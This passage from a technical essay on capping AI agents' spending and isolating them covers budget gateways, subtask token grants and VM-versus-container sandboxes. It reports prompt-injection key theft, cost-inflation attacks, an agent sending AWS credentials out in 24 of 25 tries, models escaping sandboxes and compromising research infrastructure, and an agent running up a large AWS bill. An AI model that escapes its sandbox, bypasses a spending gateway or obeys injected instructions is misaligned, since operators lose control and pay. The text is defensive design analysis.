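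The rented server also keeps running if the operator kills the agent's container or virtual machine, and the provider keeps charging for it.

### How a gateway handles a purchase

A gateway can cap this spending if it is the only component that can buy anything. It alone holds the credentials for the outside services, and it keeps an account for each task. A purchase then takes six steps:

1. The agent sends its request to the gateway with an access code that identifies the task and works nowhere else.
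2. The gateway calculates the most the request could cost. For a model call, this is the price of the input plus the price of the longest reply the gateway will allow.
3. If the maximum does not fit in what remains of the budget, the gateway refuses the request and tells the agent how much is left.
4. If it fits, the gateway reserves the maximum and saves the reservation, so that a crash cannot erase it.
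5. The gateway adds the real credentials and sends the request.
6. When the reply arrives, the gateway replaces the reservation with the real cost and passes the reply on.

An incident at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows why an agent should not hold credentials itself. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, METR had accidentally left an agent open to the public internet, and an attacker prompted it to reveal the key for its model provider, which an agent behind a gateway would not have had. The attacker used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR had received the credits for free and could not set a spending limit on its keys at the time.

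In the running example, two sub-agents share one account with a budget of 1 million tokens and 20 dollars. So far they have used 900,000 tokens and spent 11 dollars, mostly on paid searches. Model input costs 3 dollars per million tokens and output costs 15. Each sub-agent now wants to send 50,000 tokens and receive at most 8,000, so each call could use up to 58,000 tokens and cost up to 27 cents.

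| Event | Tokens used | Tokens reserved | Dollars spent | Dollars reserved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 900,000 | 0 | 11.00 | 0 |
| Sub-agent A requests its call | 900,000 | 58,000 | 11.00 | 0.27 |
| Sub-agent B requests its call, and the gateway refuses | 900,000 | 58,000 | 11.00 | 0.27 |
| A's reply arrives | 952,000 | 0 | 11.18 | 0 |
| B tries again with a shorter prompt | 952,000 | 38,000 | 11.18 | 0.21 |
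| A rents a server for up to four hours | 952,000 | 38,000 | 11.18 | 8.21 |
| B's reply arrives | 984,000 | 0 | 11.30 | 8.00 |

The gateway refuses B's first request because the two calls together could bring the total to 1,016,000 tokens. A's reply is only 2,000 tokens long, so 6,000 tokens return to the account. B then shortens its prompt to 30,000 tokens, and the call fits.

The server costs 2 dollars an hour. The gateway rejects A's first request, for five hours, because it would bring the total to 21.39 dollars. Four hours fit within the budget, bringing the total to 19.39 dollars.

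At these prices, a million tokens cost at most 15 dollars, so model calls alone would reach the token limit before the dollar limit. The dollar limit matters mainly for other purchases. To enforce it, the gateway needs a price list for every paid service and an expiry time for every rental.

### One account for all sub-agents

The sub-agents in this example cannot overspend together because the gateway keeps a single account. Microsoft describes a test without a shared account, from when it was building TokenOps, a system for controlling the cost of agents. A research agent passed its findings to a second agent that summarised them. The two had a joint budget of 2 dollars but ran in separate processes, each with its own counter that started at zero. Together they could have spent 4 dollars without failing a check. Microsoft fixed the fault by moving the count to a ledger that both agents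 share.

The gateway can also shrink a call that doesn't fit the remaining budget. *MeterRouter* (2026) presents a method for choosing a model for each agent in a group, which converts the remaining money into a limit on the length of the next reply. If 30 cents are left and the input costs 15, the reply can be at most 10,000 tokens long at the prices above. The method also rules out any model that is too expensive even for a minimal reply, and sets aside enough money for the agents that still have to run.

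Shrinking a call makes better use of the last few cents, but the reply may break off partway through a file, and the operator still pays for it. An agent whose call is refused can choose to shorten its prompt, switch to a cheaper model or stop.

### Output caps and hidden reasoning

Reservation works only if the model cannot write more than the gateway allowed for. Many current models first produce long reasoning that users do not see but providers charge for. *Token Budgets* claims that the usual cap on output length, `max_output_tokens`, does not limit this hidden reasoning, and names OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1.

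If this is right, the gateway's maximum is too low. For example, if it reserves 12 cents for 8,000 output tokens and the model also produces 40,000 hidden ones, the call costs 60 cents more than the gateway reserved.

The claim may be too broad, because a provider can define its cap to cover hidden and visible tokens together. Elsewhere, the preprint itself recommends providers' output caps as limits that no client can bypass. An operator should check the current documentation for each model, then test the cap by setting it low, asking a hard question and comparing the output tokens billed with the cap. If the cap covers both kinds of token, the reservation is safe, but a model may use up its allowance on reasoning and return no answer.

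If the cap covers only the visible output, the gateway has to set a separate limit on reasoning and include it in the reservation. In this case, Khan recommends relying mainly on providers' reasoning controls, with reservation as a second layer. He warns that first estimates of reasoning tokens can be wrong by a factor of ten. A setting such as "low effort" may reduce the average number of reasoning tokens without giving the gateway a maximum to reserve.

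### Bounded Autonomy's budgets for subtasks

A gateway can keep an agent within a limit of 1 million tokens and still let an attacker waste most of them. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who control some of what the agent reads, such as web pages, database records and error messages, but cannot directly control the agent or change the gateway or its records. These attackers want to run up the bill, so an attack can succeed even if the agent completes its task.

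The paper describes three attacks. The first adds text that stays in the conversation, so the operator pays for it again with every call. The second makes a tool return an enormous result. The third sends the agent false error messages with instructions to try again.

The defence divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add new ones. A trusted program outside the agent, called the Host, opens each subtask only after checking that the subtasks it depends on are complete. The Host checks the business records, for example to see whether an order changed, and ignores the agent's claim to have finished.

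Each subtask then receives a single grant of tokens:

grant = 1.02 × the larger of *Y* and *q*.

*Y* is estimated from earlier runs without attacks and set high enough to cover nearly all of them, and *q* is the most tokens the subtask's first model call could use. If *Y* is 60,000 and *q* is 20,000, the grant is 61,200 tokens. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask does not produce another grant.

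A subtask can run out of tokens even without an attack, so the Host reserves 10% of the total budget for recovery and allows at most three recovery attempts per run. Nothing can refill this reserve, because an attacker could otherwise obtain more tokens by causing repeated failures. In each recovery, the agent starts a fresh conversation containing only facts the Host has confirmed, which removes any text an attacker planted earlier.

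The gateway reserves and settles tokens much as described above, and its records must always add up to the total budget. Partway through a run, they might read:

1,000,000 = 400,000 used + 58,000 reserved + 42,000 left in open subtasks + 400,000 not yet granted + 100,000 for recovery.

The gateway also checks the result of each call before passing it to the agent. It can withhold a suspicious result, but the operator still pays for the call.

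### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, most of them customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. The comparison agent had the same subtasks but none of the new budgets or checks. Without attacks, both agents completed 76% of the tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. They used an average of 179,800 tokens with the new budgets and checks and 179,400 without them.

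The strongest version of each attack gave these results with the same model:

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to four insertions of 128 KiB of text | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence helped most against enormous tool results. A single 512 KiB result raised average use to 912,800 tokens, and the defence cut this by 76.9%, to about 211,000. The share of completed tasks fell by 3 percentage points. With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same attack led to about 720,000 tokens without the defence and 186,000 with it.

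Under attack, the agent completed 55–64% of tasks with the recovery pool and 21–31% without it, depending on the attack. The runs used less than 40% of the pool on average.

These results do not show how much each part of the defence contributes to the savings. The comparison agent had no token budget, and the defence also limits the size of tool results, which by itself could prevent much of the damage from a 512 KiB reply. An agent with only that limit and a plain cap on tokens would have been a useful third comparison. The attacks followed a fixed script, but a real attacker could study the thresholds and stay just below them.

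The method suits tasks that an operator can divide up beforehand and verify in a database. A coding agent often doesn't know which files it has to change until it has looked for the fault, so its subtasks are harder to define in advance.

### Keeping the agent from bypassing the gateway

All of Bounded Autonomy's guarantees depend on every model and tool call passing through the gateway. Chen and colleagues exclude bypasses from their threat model, along with attacks on the Host and failures in the provider's token limits. If a provider reports more tokens than the gateway reserved, the gateway stops the run, but the provider has already charged for them.

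For an agent that can run shell commands, the operator has to make this assumption true by keeping working credentials out of the sandbox and blocking every network route except the one through the gateway. A container or virtual machine can enforce the network rule, which lets the gateway count the dollars spent, but it can't count them itself.

The ledger in Bounded Autonomy covers only model tokens. Tool calls have separate limits, including a maximum of 400 calls per run and 120 seconds per call. These limits do not cap spending through the tools, since a two-second call can rent a server for a month.

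### Agent libOS charges the whole family

Bounded Autonomy divides a budget among subtasks. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) treats each agent as a process that can start child processes, and counts every action against the budgets of the agent that performed it and all its ancestors.

Suppose an agent has 1 million tokens left, its child has 400,000 and its grandchild has 100,000. If the grandchild uses 52,000 tokens, the three balances fall to 948,000, 348,000 and 48,000. Starting more descendants therefore never increases the total number of tokens that the agent and its descendants can use.

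Agent libOS also reserves the maximum before a call and settles it afterwards. Zhang gives particular attention to calls with an unknown outcome, such as when the connection breaks after the request is sent. The provider may never have received the request, or it may have carried it out and only the reply was lost. Suppose this happens with the 8-dollar server rental in the running example. If the gateway treats the call as failed, releases the 8 dollars and tries again, the operator could end up with two servers and a 16-dollar bill.

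Agent libOS releases a reservation only after confirming that the action never started. If the action may have started and no better measurement is available, it charges the full maximum and does not repeat the request automatically. Some services accept a unique identifier with each request, so they can recognise a repeat and avoid carrying out the same request twice. Bounded Autonomy similarly keeps the tokens reserved until it can establish what happened.

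If reservations are kept after a connection breaks, a few broken connections could lock up most of a small budget even if none of the requests went through. But releasing the reservations would mean the budget was no longer a hard cap.

Zhang states that the system's counters do not measure money or the provider's bill. One recorded model call can include several attempts to reach the provider, so there can be more physical requests than recorded calls. An operator who wants to enforce the 20-dollar limit would have to add prices and compare the records with the bill. The main test results concern permissions, with no unauthorised effects in any of the 119 cases counted. They provide little evidence of how well the system enforces its budgets.

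### Limits per request, per run and per account

A gateway can apply its limits to one request, to one run of an agent or to a whole account with a provider. A cap of 50 cents per request prevents a single huge call but allows 1,000 ordinary ones. A cap on the account eventually stops all spending, but it may also cut off other agents that use the same key. The 20-dollar budget in the running example applies to a run, so the gateway has to track which requests belong to the same run.

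LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes how a widely used gateway limits an agent's calls and spending. Each request carries a session identifier, and the operator can limit a session to, for example, 25 calls and $5. LiteLLM adds the cost after each successful call and checks the total before the next one. In the documentation's example, the session stops at $5.0032, about a third of a cent over the limit. Several calls at once can overshoot the cap by much more. According to *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026), services that sell access to language models normally enforce budgets this way, counting actual spending and stopping service after it crosses the limit.

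Two details matter more with a malicious agent. The caller supplies the session identifier. LiteLLM can reject requests without one, but the page describes no check that an agent keeps using the same one. An agent that invents a new identifier could receive another 5 dollars, so a component outside the agent's control should add the identifier. The session counters also expire after an hour by default, so a four-hour run could spend about 20 dollars under a 5-dollar cap if it starts a new count every hour. The operator can prevent this by setting the expiry well above the longest permitted run.

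TokenOps also gives every call a run identifier, even when the agents run in different processes or use different providers. It can switch to a cheaper model when spending reaches about 80% of the budget, shorten the next reply, or halt the run until an operator restarts it. By default, each process reads a local copy of total spending and updates the shared ledger only after the call, so two agents can both start a call based on an old total. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before each call, which adds a short network delay.

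TokenOps enforces its decisions in a wrapper around the agent's model client. This makes it easy to add, but a malicious agent can bypass it, as it can any other library-level check.

Microsoft reports that in 27 test runs, TokenOps reduced the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67% to 96%. The baseline had no cost control. A run that finished within the cap could still have produced a wrong answer, and Microsoft acknowledges that its system cannot determine whether the spending was worthwhile.

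AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends combining limits on each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. An operator might allow $0.50 per cycle, $20 per task and $100 per day. The first limit would catch one unusually expensive step, the second a long retry loop, and the third a fault that affected many tasks at once. AWS advises checking the limits before each call and enforcing them outside the agent's loop, so that a manipulated prompt cannot switch them off. It also suggests slowing agents down as they approach a daily limit, which gives people time to react but doesn't cap the total.

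### Why billing data comes too late

Cloud providers offer budget alerts, but these depend on billing records. According to AWS documentation quoted in Waxell's *AI Agent Cost Controls* (2026), an article by a company that sells such controls, AWS Budgets updates its figures up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart. At 54 dollars an hour, a retry loop would use up a 20-dollar budget in about 22 minutes and could spend 432–648 dollars between two updates.

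AWS can also act on an alert, for example by withdrawing permission to start new servers. This limits further losses, but only after the figures arrive. The delay matters much less to a company whose staff rent a few servers a week.

Quotas work faster because the provider checks them when it receives a request. If the account may run at most three servers at 2 dollars an hour each, the agent can spend no more than 6 dollars an hour on them, however quickly it sends requests. But this quota limits how many servers run at once, not total spending, so those three servers would still use up 20 dollars in three hours and 20 minutes.

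An agent can run up a bill beyond the cost of its model calls, as a case from May 2026 shows. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent said its user had given it an AWS key. The user stopped it after about a day and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

According to Waxell's summary of the post, the user blamed the agent for repeatedly deploying the same template, which created new servers and other services each time, and later said that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894. The amounts come from the user's own messages. The case is weak evidence about budget alerts because it is unclear whether any were active. But if the user's explanation is correct, a limit on model tokens would not have prevented the charges, because they came from the servers. A gateway that held the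 AWS key could have refused the second deployment.

### Ending a run and its purchases

When a run ends, the operator has to stop its purchases as well as its processes. The gateway first closes the task's account and refuses new requests. It then revokes the agent's access code and any other credentials the agent obtained during the run, such as a login for a server it rented.

Revoking a credential means telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it. Deleting the agent's copy leaves the credential valid. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that an attacker's agent found an access token in the history of a code repository. Someone had deleted the token from the current code, but the service still accepted it. The agent used it to take control of a customer's workspace and obtain temporary AWS credentials.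 Destroying an agent's virtual machine doesn't revoke its keys either, so anyone who copied one can keep using it elsewhere.

Some temporary credentials cannot be revoked before they expire. If one has 30 minutes left and allows the agent to spend up to 6 dollars an hour, the gateway should keep 3 dollars in reserve until the credential expires.

The operator also has to shut down everything the agent started, which is much easier if the gateway labels each purchase with the run's identifier and keeps a list. The operator should revoke the agent's credentials first, because a script on one rented server might otherwise start another during the cleanup. The cleanup needs a separate credential that the agent has never held. Afterwards, the operator can check the provider's inventory for anything missing from the gateway's list, such as a disk that remains after its server has been deleted.

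The gateway should keep each reservation until the provider confirms that the charges have stopped. In the running example, the run has spent 11.30 dollars and reserved another 8 for the server. If the server ran for half an hour and the provider charges by the minute, it cost 1 dollar. The gateway then releases the other 7 and closes the account at 12.30 dollars.

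## Whether a malicious agent calls for a virtual machine

A container is usually enough for a runaway agent, because a retry loop does not attack the kernel that limits it. The argument for putting a malicious agent in a virtual machine has four steps:

1. The agent can run code of its choice.
2. Whoever controls the kernel that enforces a limit can lift that limit.
3. A shared kernel gives an attacker more to work on than a hypervisor does.
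4. A capable agent may find a flaw in the kernel.

If these claims are all true, a malicious agent may escape limits that would stop a runaway one. The claim about controlling the kernel is true almost by definition, but whether the others are true depends on the agent and the sandbox.

An operator also has to decide in advance whether to treat an agent as malicious, but an agent that starts a task honestly can turn malicious after reading a hostile web page. In one prompt injection test reported in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. At the lower rate, an operator whose agents met 10,000 such attempts could expect about ten to succeed. Real attacks may be easier or harder than the test, but any agent that reads material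 from strangers could end up following an attacker's instructions.

### Agents without a shell

Some agents cannot run code. A customer-service agent, for example, might have tools only to look up orders, change addresses and issue refunds. The agent fills in an order number or an amount, and the company's software carries out the request. Such an agent has little opportunity to attack a kernel, so a virtual machine would add little protection. A cap on refunds, enforced by the software that sends the payments, would help much more.

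An agent without a shell can sometimes still run code if it has a tool that writes files. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that many coding tools automatically run commands stored in configuration files. An agent that can edit such a file can therefore get its own code to run, sometimes outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed three related flaws in Claude Code that let code from a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the project's folder.

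Other tools contain an interpreter or process complicated input. A database may run scripts, and a program that opens documents may have a flaw that a crafted document can trigger. The operator therefore has to check what each tool can do with the text or files an agent gives it.

Coding agents must be able to run the code they write, since they have to test it. NVIDIA observes that other agents increasingly write short scripts to carry out their tasks, so fewer agents are likely to lack this ability.

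### How much of the host kernel each sandbox uses

According to Agache and colleagues, a virtual machine improves security mainly because the agent's code interacts with hardware and fairly simple software instead of the host's whole operating system. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* provides some evidence from 2020, when researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison recorded which lines of the host's Linux kernel ran while the same programs ran in different sandboxes.

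The tests ran on a server with a ten-core Intel E5-2640 v4 processor and 64 GB of memory. Four small test programs did calculations, sent network traffic, allocated memory and wrote files, each for ten minutes. The table combines the results of all four.

| Sandbox | Kernel lines that ran at least once | Share of 806,318 lines | System calls the host allows |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 63,163 | 7.8% | All, about 350 |
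| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.6% | 36 |
| Container | 90,595 | 11.2% | All but 44 |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.3% | 53, or 68 with the host's network code |

Containers, gVisor and Firecracker all used more of the host kernel than an ordinary process. Firecracker used only 15% fewer lines of kernel code than a container. gVisor used slightly more than a container, although its Sentry handles many requests itself, and the host still did work such as checking gVisor's network packets and managing the files underneath it.

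Despite this result, a guest kernel may still help keep an agent away from the host's kernel, because code that runs does not necessarily contain a flaw, and an attacker can exploit a flaw only by reaching it with the right input. The test programs were well behaved and stayed in commonly used parts of the kernel. An attacker would also try the rarely used parts, where research cited by Agache and colleagues found all but 3% of kernel bugs. A container leaves an attacker about 300 system calls for reaching those parts, whereas Firecracker's process can make 36, or 24 by Agache and colleagues' count.

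The line count also doesn't show which program makes the requests to the host kernel. In the memory test, one kernel function ran more than a million times with the container, 5,382 times with gVisor and 3,741 times with Firecracker. In a container, the agent's program makes the requests itself and chooses their inputs. With gVisor the Sentry makes them, and with Firecracker the monitor does, so an agent would usually have to take over that program before it could send the host kernel a malformed request.

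Virtualization also exposes some code that a container does not. In the calculation test, Firecracker used 7,403 lines of kernel code that neither of the others used, including about 2,700 in KVM. A flaw in KVM could help a guest escape, but a program in an ordinary container normally can't reach KVM.

The researchers caution that small tests give only a hint about security, and that a short list of permitted system calls helps little if those calls lead to the flawed code. Neither column of the table can therefore show which sandbox is safer. The better reason to prefer a microVM is that much less code has to withstand requests directly from the agent. That argument is based on the microVM's design, and the 2020 measurements neither prove nor refute it.

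### Evidence that agents find the flaws

For *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues planted known weaknesses in 18 container setups. Every model in the first round failed the hardest ones, but Claude Mythos Preview has since escaped from all 18 at least once. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolation from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Abdollahi and colleagues cite a later OpenAI report describing several agents escaping from different sandboxes during training.

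None of this measures how often an agent would escape from a carefully maintained container. Marchand and colleagues told the models to escape and made sure a way out existed, and OpenAI's models had reduced safeguards. But the argument depends only on a capable agent being able to find a flaw, and the evidence for that is now strong. Because models are improving quickly on the benchmark, operators also should not rely on results from older ones.

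A token budget limits how long an agent can search for a way out. The runs with newer models allowed up to 100 million tokens, 100 times the limit in the running example. But most successful attempts in the first round took fewer than 25 messages, so a cap of 1 million tokens may do little to prevent an escape.

Marchand and colleagues did not test escapes from hypervisors, so their results cannot show that a virtual machine would have done better. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which says the separation between standard containers is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. The centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program does not need.

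A hypervisor can fail too. According to Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped three times from an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine on a developer's computer. This was one tester's machine, and QEMU has far more code than Firecracker, so the result may not apply to a Firecracker microVM. But Firecracker also depends on KVM and the host kernel, so it might not hold indefinitely against a model with these skills.

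A malicious agent that can run code may be able to remove a container's limits, so they are not hard caps. A virtual machine makes the limits considerably harder to remove, but not impossible. If the agent has strong hacking skills, the operator should also plan for an escape, for example by keeping other customers' work and all credentials for paid services off the same physical machine.

### Failures that a virtual machine does not repair

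Many agents could cause harm without attacking any kernel. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp filters in its products have been dependable, but a network proxy that it wrote itself failed.

The proxy belonged to Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Its network rules permitted connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get the agent to send the user's documents through that service to an attacker's account. The virtual machine worked as intended but did not prevent this. Anthropic concluded that permission to contact a service amounts to permission to use everything the service offers.

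In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 attempts. A virtual machine would have prevented this only if it had not contained the credentials, or if its network rules had blocked the address.

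Misconfiguration is also a common problem. In an SC Media commentary, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, describes seven cases in which popular coding tools failed because trusted software outside the sandbox acted on something the agent had produced. Karliner has a commercial interest in the subject, but Marchand and colleagues also found that models escaped most reliably from containers with simple configuration mistakes. Moving a badly configured agent into a virtual machine can leave the mistake in place.

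NVIDIA's priorities support this objection. Its guidance makes three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to approved destinations.
- Block file writes outside the agent's working folder.
- Block all changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

NVIDIA lists virtualization as a recommended control rather than a mandatory one, along with measures such as keeping secrets away from the agent. It chose the mandatory controls because they stop the most serious attacks that prompt injection makes possible. These controls are meant to prevent theft and the takeover of a developer's computer, and none of them caps processor time, memory or spending.

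Prasakis separates two boundaries that are easy to confuse. The host boundary protects the host from the agent, and the network boundary controls what the agent exchanges with the rest of the network. He counts the controls that OpenAI's agents bypassed in July as part of the network boundary. A virtual machine mainly strengthens the host boundary, which protects the caps on cores and memory. Caps on tokens and dollars depend mostly on the network boundary.

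### Why network and file rules need protection too

The objection shows that a virtual machine is not enough, but the operator may still need one, because network and file rules also need an enforcement point that the agent cannot alter.

NVIDIA wants the operating system, rather than the application, to enforce the network and file rules. In a container, the host kernel enforces them, so an agent that took over the kernel could remove them along with the memory limit.

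Claude Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic enforces two of them outside the guest kernel, so they would still work if an agent gained full rights in the virtual machine. The other four depend on the guest. The fix for the document leak probably does too. It is a new proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own access token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish genuine Cowork requests from others. An agent that controlled the guest kernel might be able to bypass the proxy.

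A separate computer can replace the virtual machine here. The operator could run the agent's container on a dedicated eight-core machine, enforce the network rules on a separate firewall and hold the paid accounts at a gateway. If the agent took over the machine's kernel, it could use all eight cores, or 28,800 core-seconds an hour, until someone switched the machine off. It still could not reach a forbidden address or spend more than 20 dollars through the gateway. This gives strong protection but requires a whole computer for each agent.

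Asking a person to approve every action gives much weaker protection. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests, and it believes they paid less attention as they received more of them. When it added a sandbox enforced by the operating system, the number of requests fell by 84%. Having fewer requests to review may help users notice unusual ones.

### Start-up time

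A virtual machine has to boot its own kernel, which could slow agents down. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which runs every agent job in a new Firecracker guest, reports a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. That figure comes from the original 2020 work on Firecracker, not a new measurement.

A typical coding task takes 5 to 11 minutes, so if the guest needs 300 milliseconds to boot, that is at most 0.1% of the task's time. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues measured, starting the container and the agent program took 31–48% of the total time, which would be at least 93 seconds of a five-minute task. An operator who wants faster agents can therefore save more time by shortening that startup than by eliminating the guest's boot.

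The delay matters much more when each sandbox does very little. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a 50-millisecond Python call, for which a container or microVM can add disproportionate overhead. A 300-millisecond boot would take six times as long as the call itself. Sandlock instead uses host kernel features to confine ordinary processes, and aims to start in less than 10 milliseconds. This suits a program that might do harm by mistake, but a malicious one could again attack the kernel it shares with the host.

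An operator doesn't need a new guest for every call. If an agent makes 1,000 such calls, which take 50 seconds in total, booting a guest for each one adds 300 seconds, while running them all in one guest adds 0.3 seconds. Calls that share a guest can interfere with one another, which is acceptable when they belong to the same agent and share its budget. If the calls come from different customers, the operator can keep a supply of guests that have already booted, or run suitable calculations in a language virtual machine.

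### Memory

Firecracker adds less than 5 MB of overhead per guest, about 0.1% of the running example's 4 GB. USENIX's *Musings* (2020) highlights Agache and colleagues' account of running more than 8,000 microVMs on a high-end server. At 5 MB each, the monitors for 8,000 guests would take up 40 GB.

Such numbers are realistic only for small guests. If 8,000 coding agents each needed 4 GB at the same moment, the server would need 32 TB of memory. Agents rarely reach their peaks together, so the server could have less, but virtual machines make this harder because a guest kernel may not return memory to the host after a test suite finishes and releases it.

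*TideSand* (2026) includes measurements of two agent tasks in which processor use came in bursts, while memory stayed occupied between them. A waiting agent can therefore leave its cores to others but still hold its memory. Some newer systems try to recover that memory. AgentZip, for example, compresses an agent's memory while the model is working and starts restoring it before the agent needs it again. For an operator with hundreds of agents, idle memory is likely to be a bigger burden than the boot time or the 5 MB for each monitor.

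### Network and disk speed

The Wisconsin researchers also compared speeds on their ten-core server, using Firecracker 0.19.1 and a gVisor release from January 2020. All the sandboxes did calculations at about the same speed. A small network message and its reply took 146 microseconds without a sandbox, 149 from a container, 319 from gVisor and 371 from Firecracker. These differences are too small to notice beside a model call that lasts seconds.

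For large transfers over a 10-gigabit connection, Firecracker was about as fast as an ordinary process, while gVisor reached only 0.8 gigabits per second with its own network code and 3 with the host's. Many internet connections are slower than 0.8 gigabits per second, and at that speed a 500 MB package downloads in about 5 seconds.

File read speeds were similar across the sandboxes when none of the data was already in memory. Firecracker's writes appeared much faster because it did not ensure that the data had reached the disk. gVisor was the slowest at allocating memory in small pieces.

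These results are more than six years old, and the software has been changing quickly. gVisor's network speed had risen by nearly 800% in the ten months before the test. The results are therefore a better guide to which kinds of work each design makes difficult than to today's speeds.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a more recent deployment, in which healthcare agents run in gVisor on Kubernetes and call models through AWS. gVisor adds about 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a model's reply takes 500–3,000 milliseconds. For a task with 15 connections, the extra delay is at most 75 milliseconds. Sequential file reads take about 20–40% longer, but this hardly affects these agents because they spend most of their time waiting for the model.

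The slower reads may noticeably delay a coding agent, because it installs packages, searches projects and runs tests, each of which can involve thousands of files. If a task includes one minute of sequential reading, an extra 20–40% adds 12–24 seconds. The operator should run and time a real build and test suite in each sandbox before choosing one, since some build tools also depend on Linux details that gVisor does not reproduce exactly.

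### Reliability and monitoring

When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, startup failures were a bigger difficulty than speed. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, users could not ask Claude what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and left in the virtual machine only the code that the agent runs.

Companies also found that their security software could not monitor programs inside the guest. Such software normally checks the programs on an employee's computer for suspicious behaviour, but the whole guest appears as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, and acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. To catch an agent mining cryptocurrency within its two cores, for example, an operator would have to add monitoring inside the guest, where a malicious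 agent might disable it, or look for signs in the guest's outgoing network traffic.
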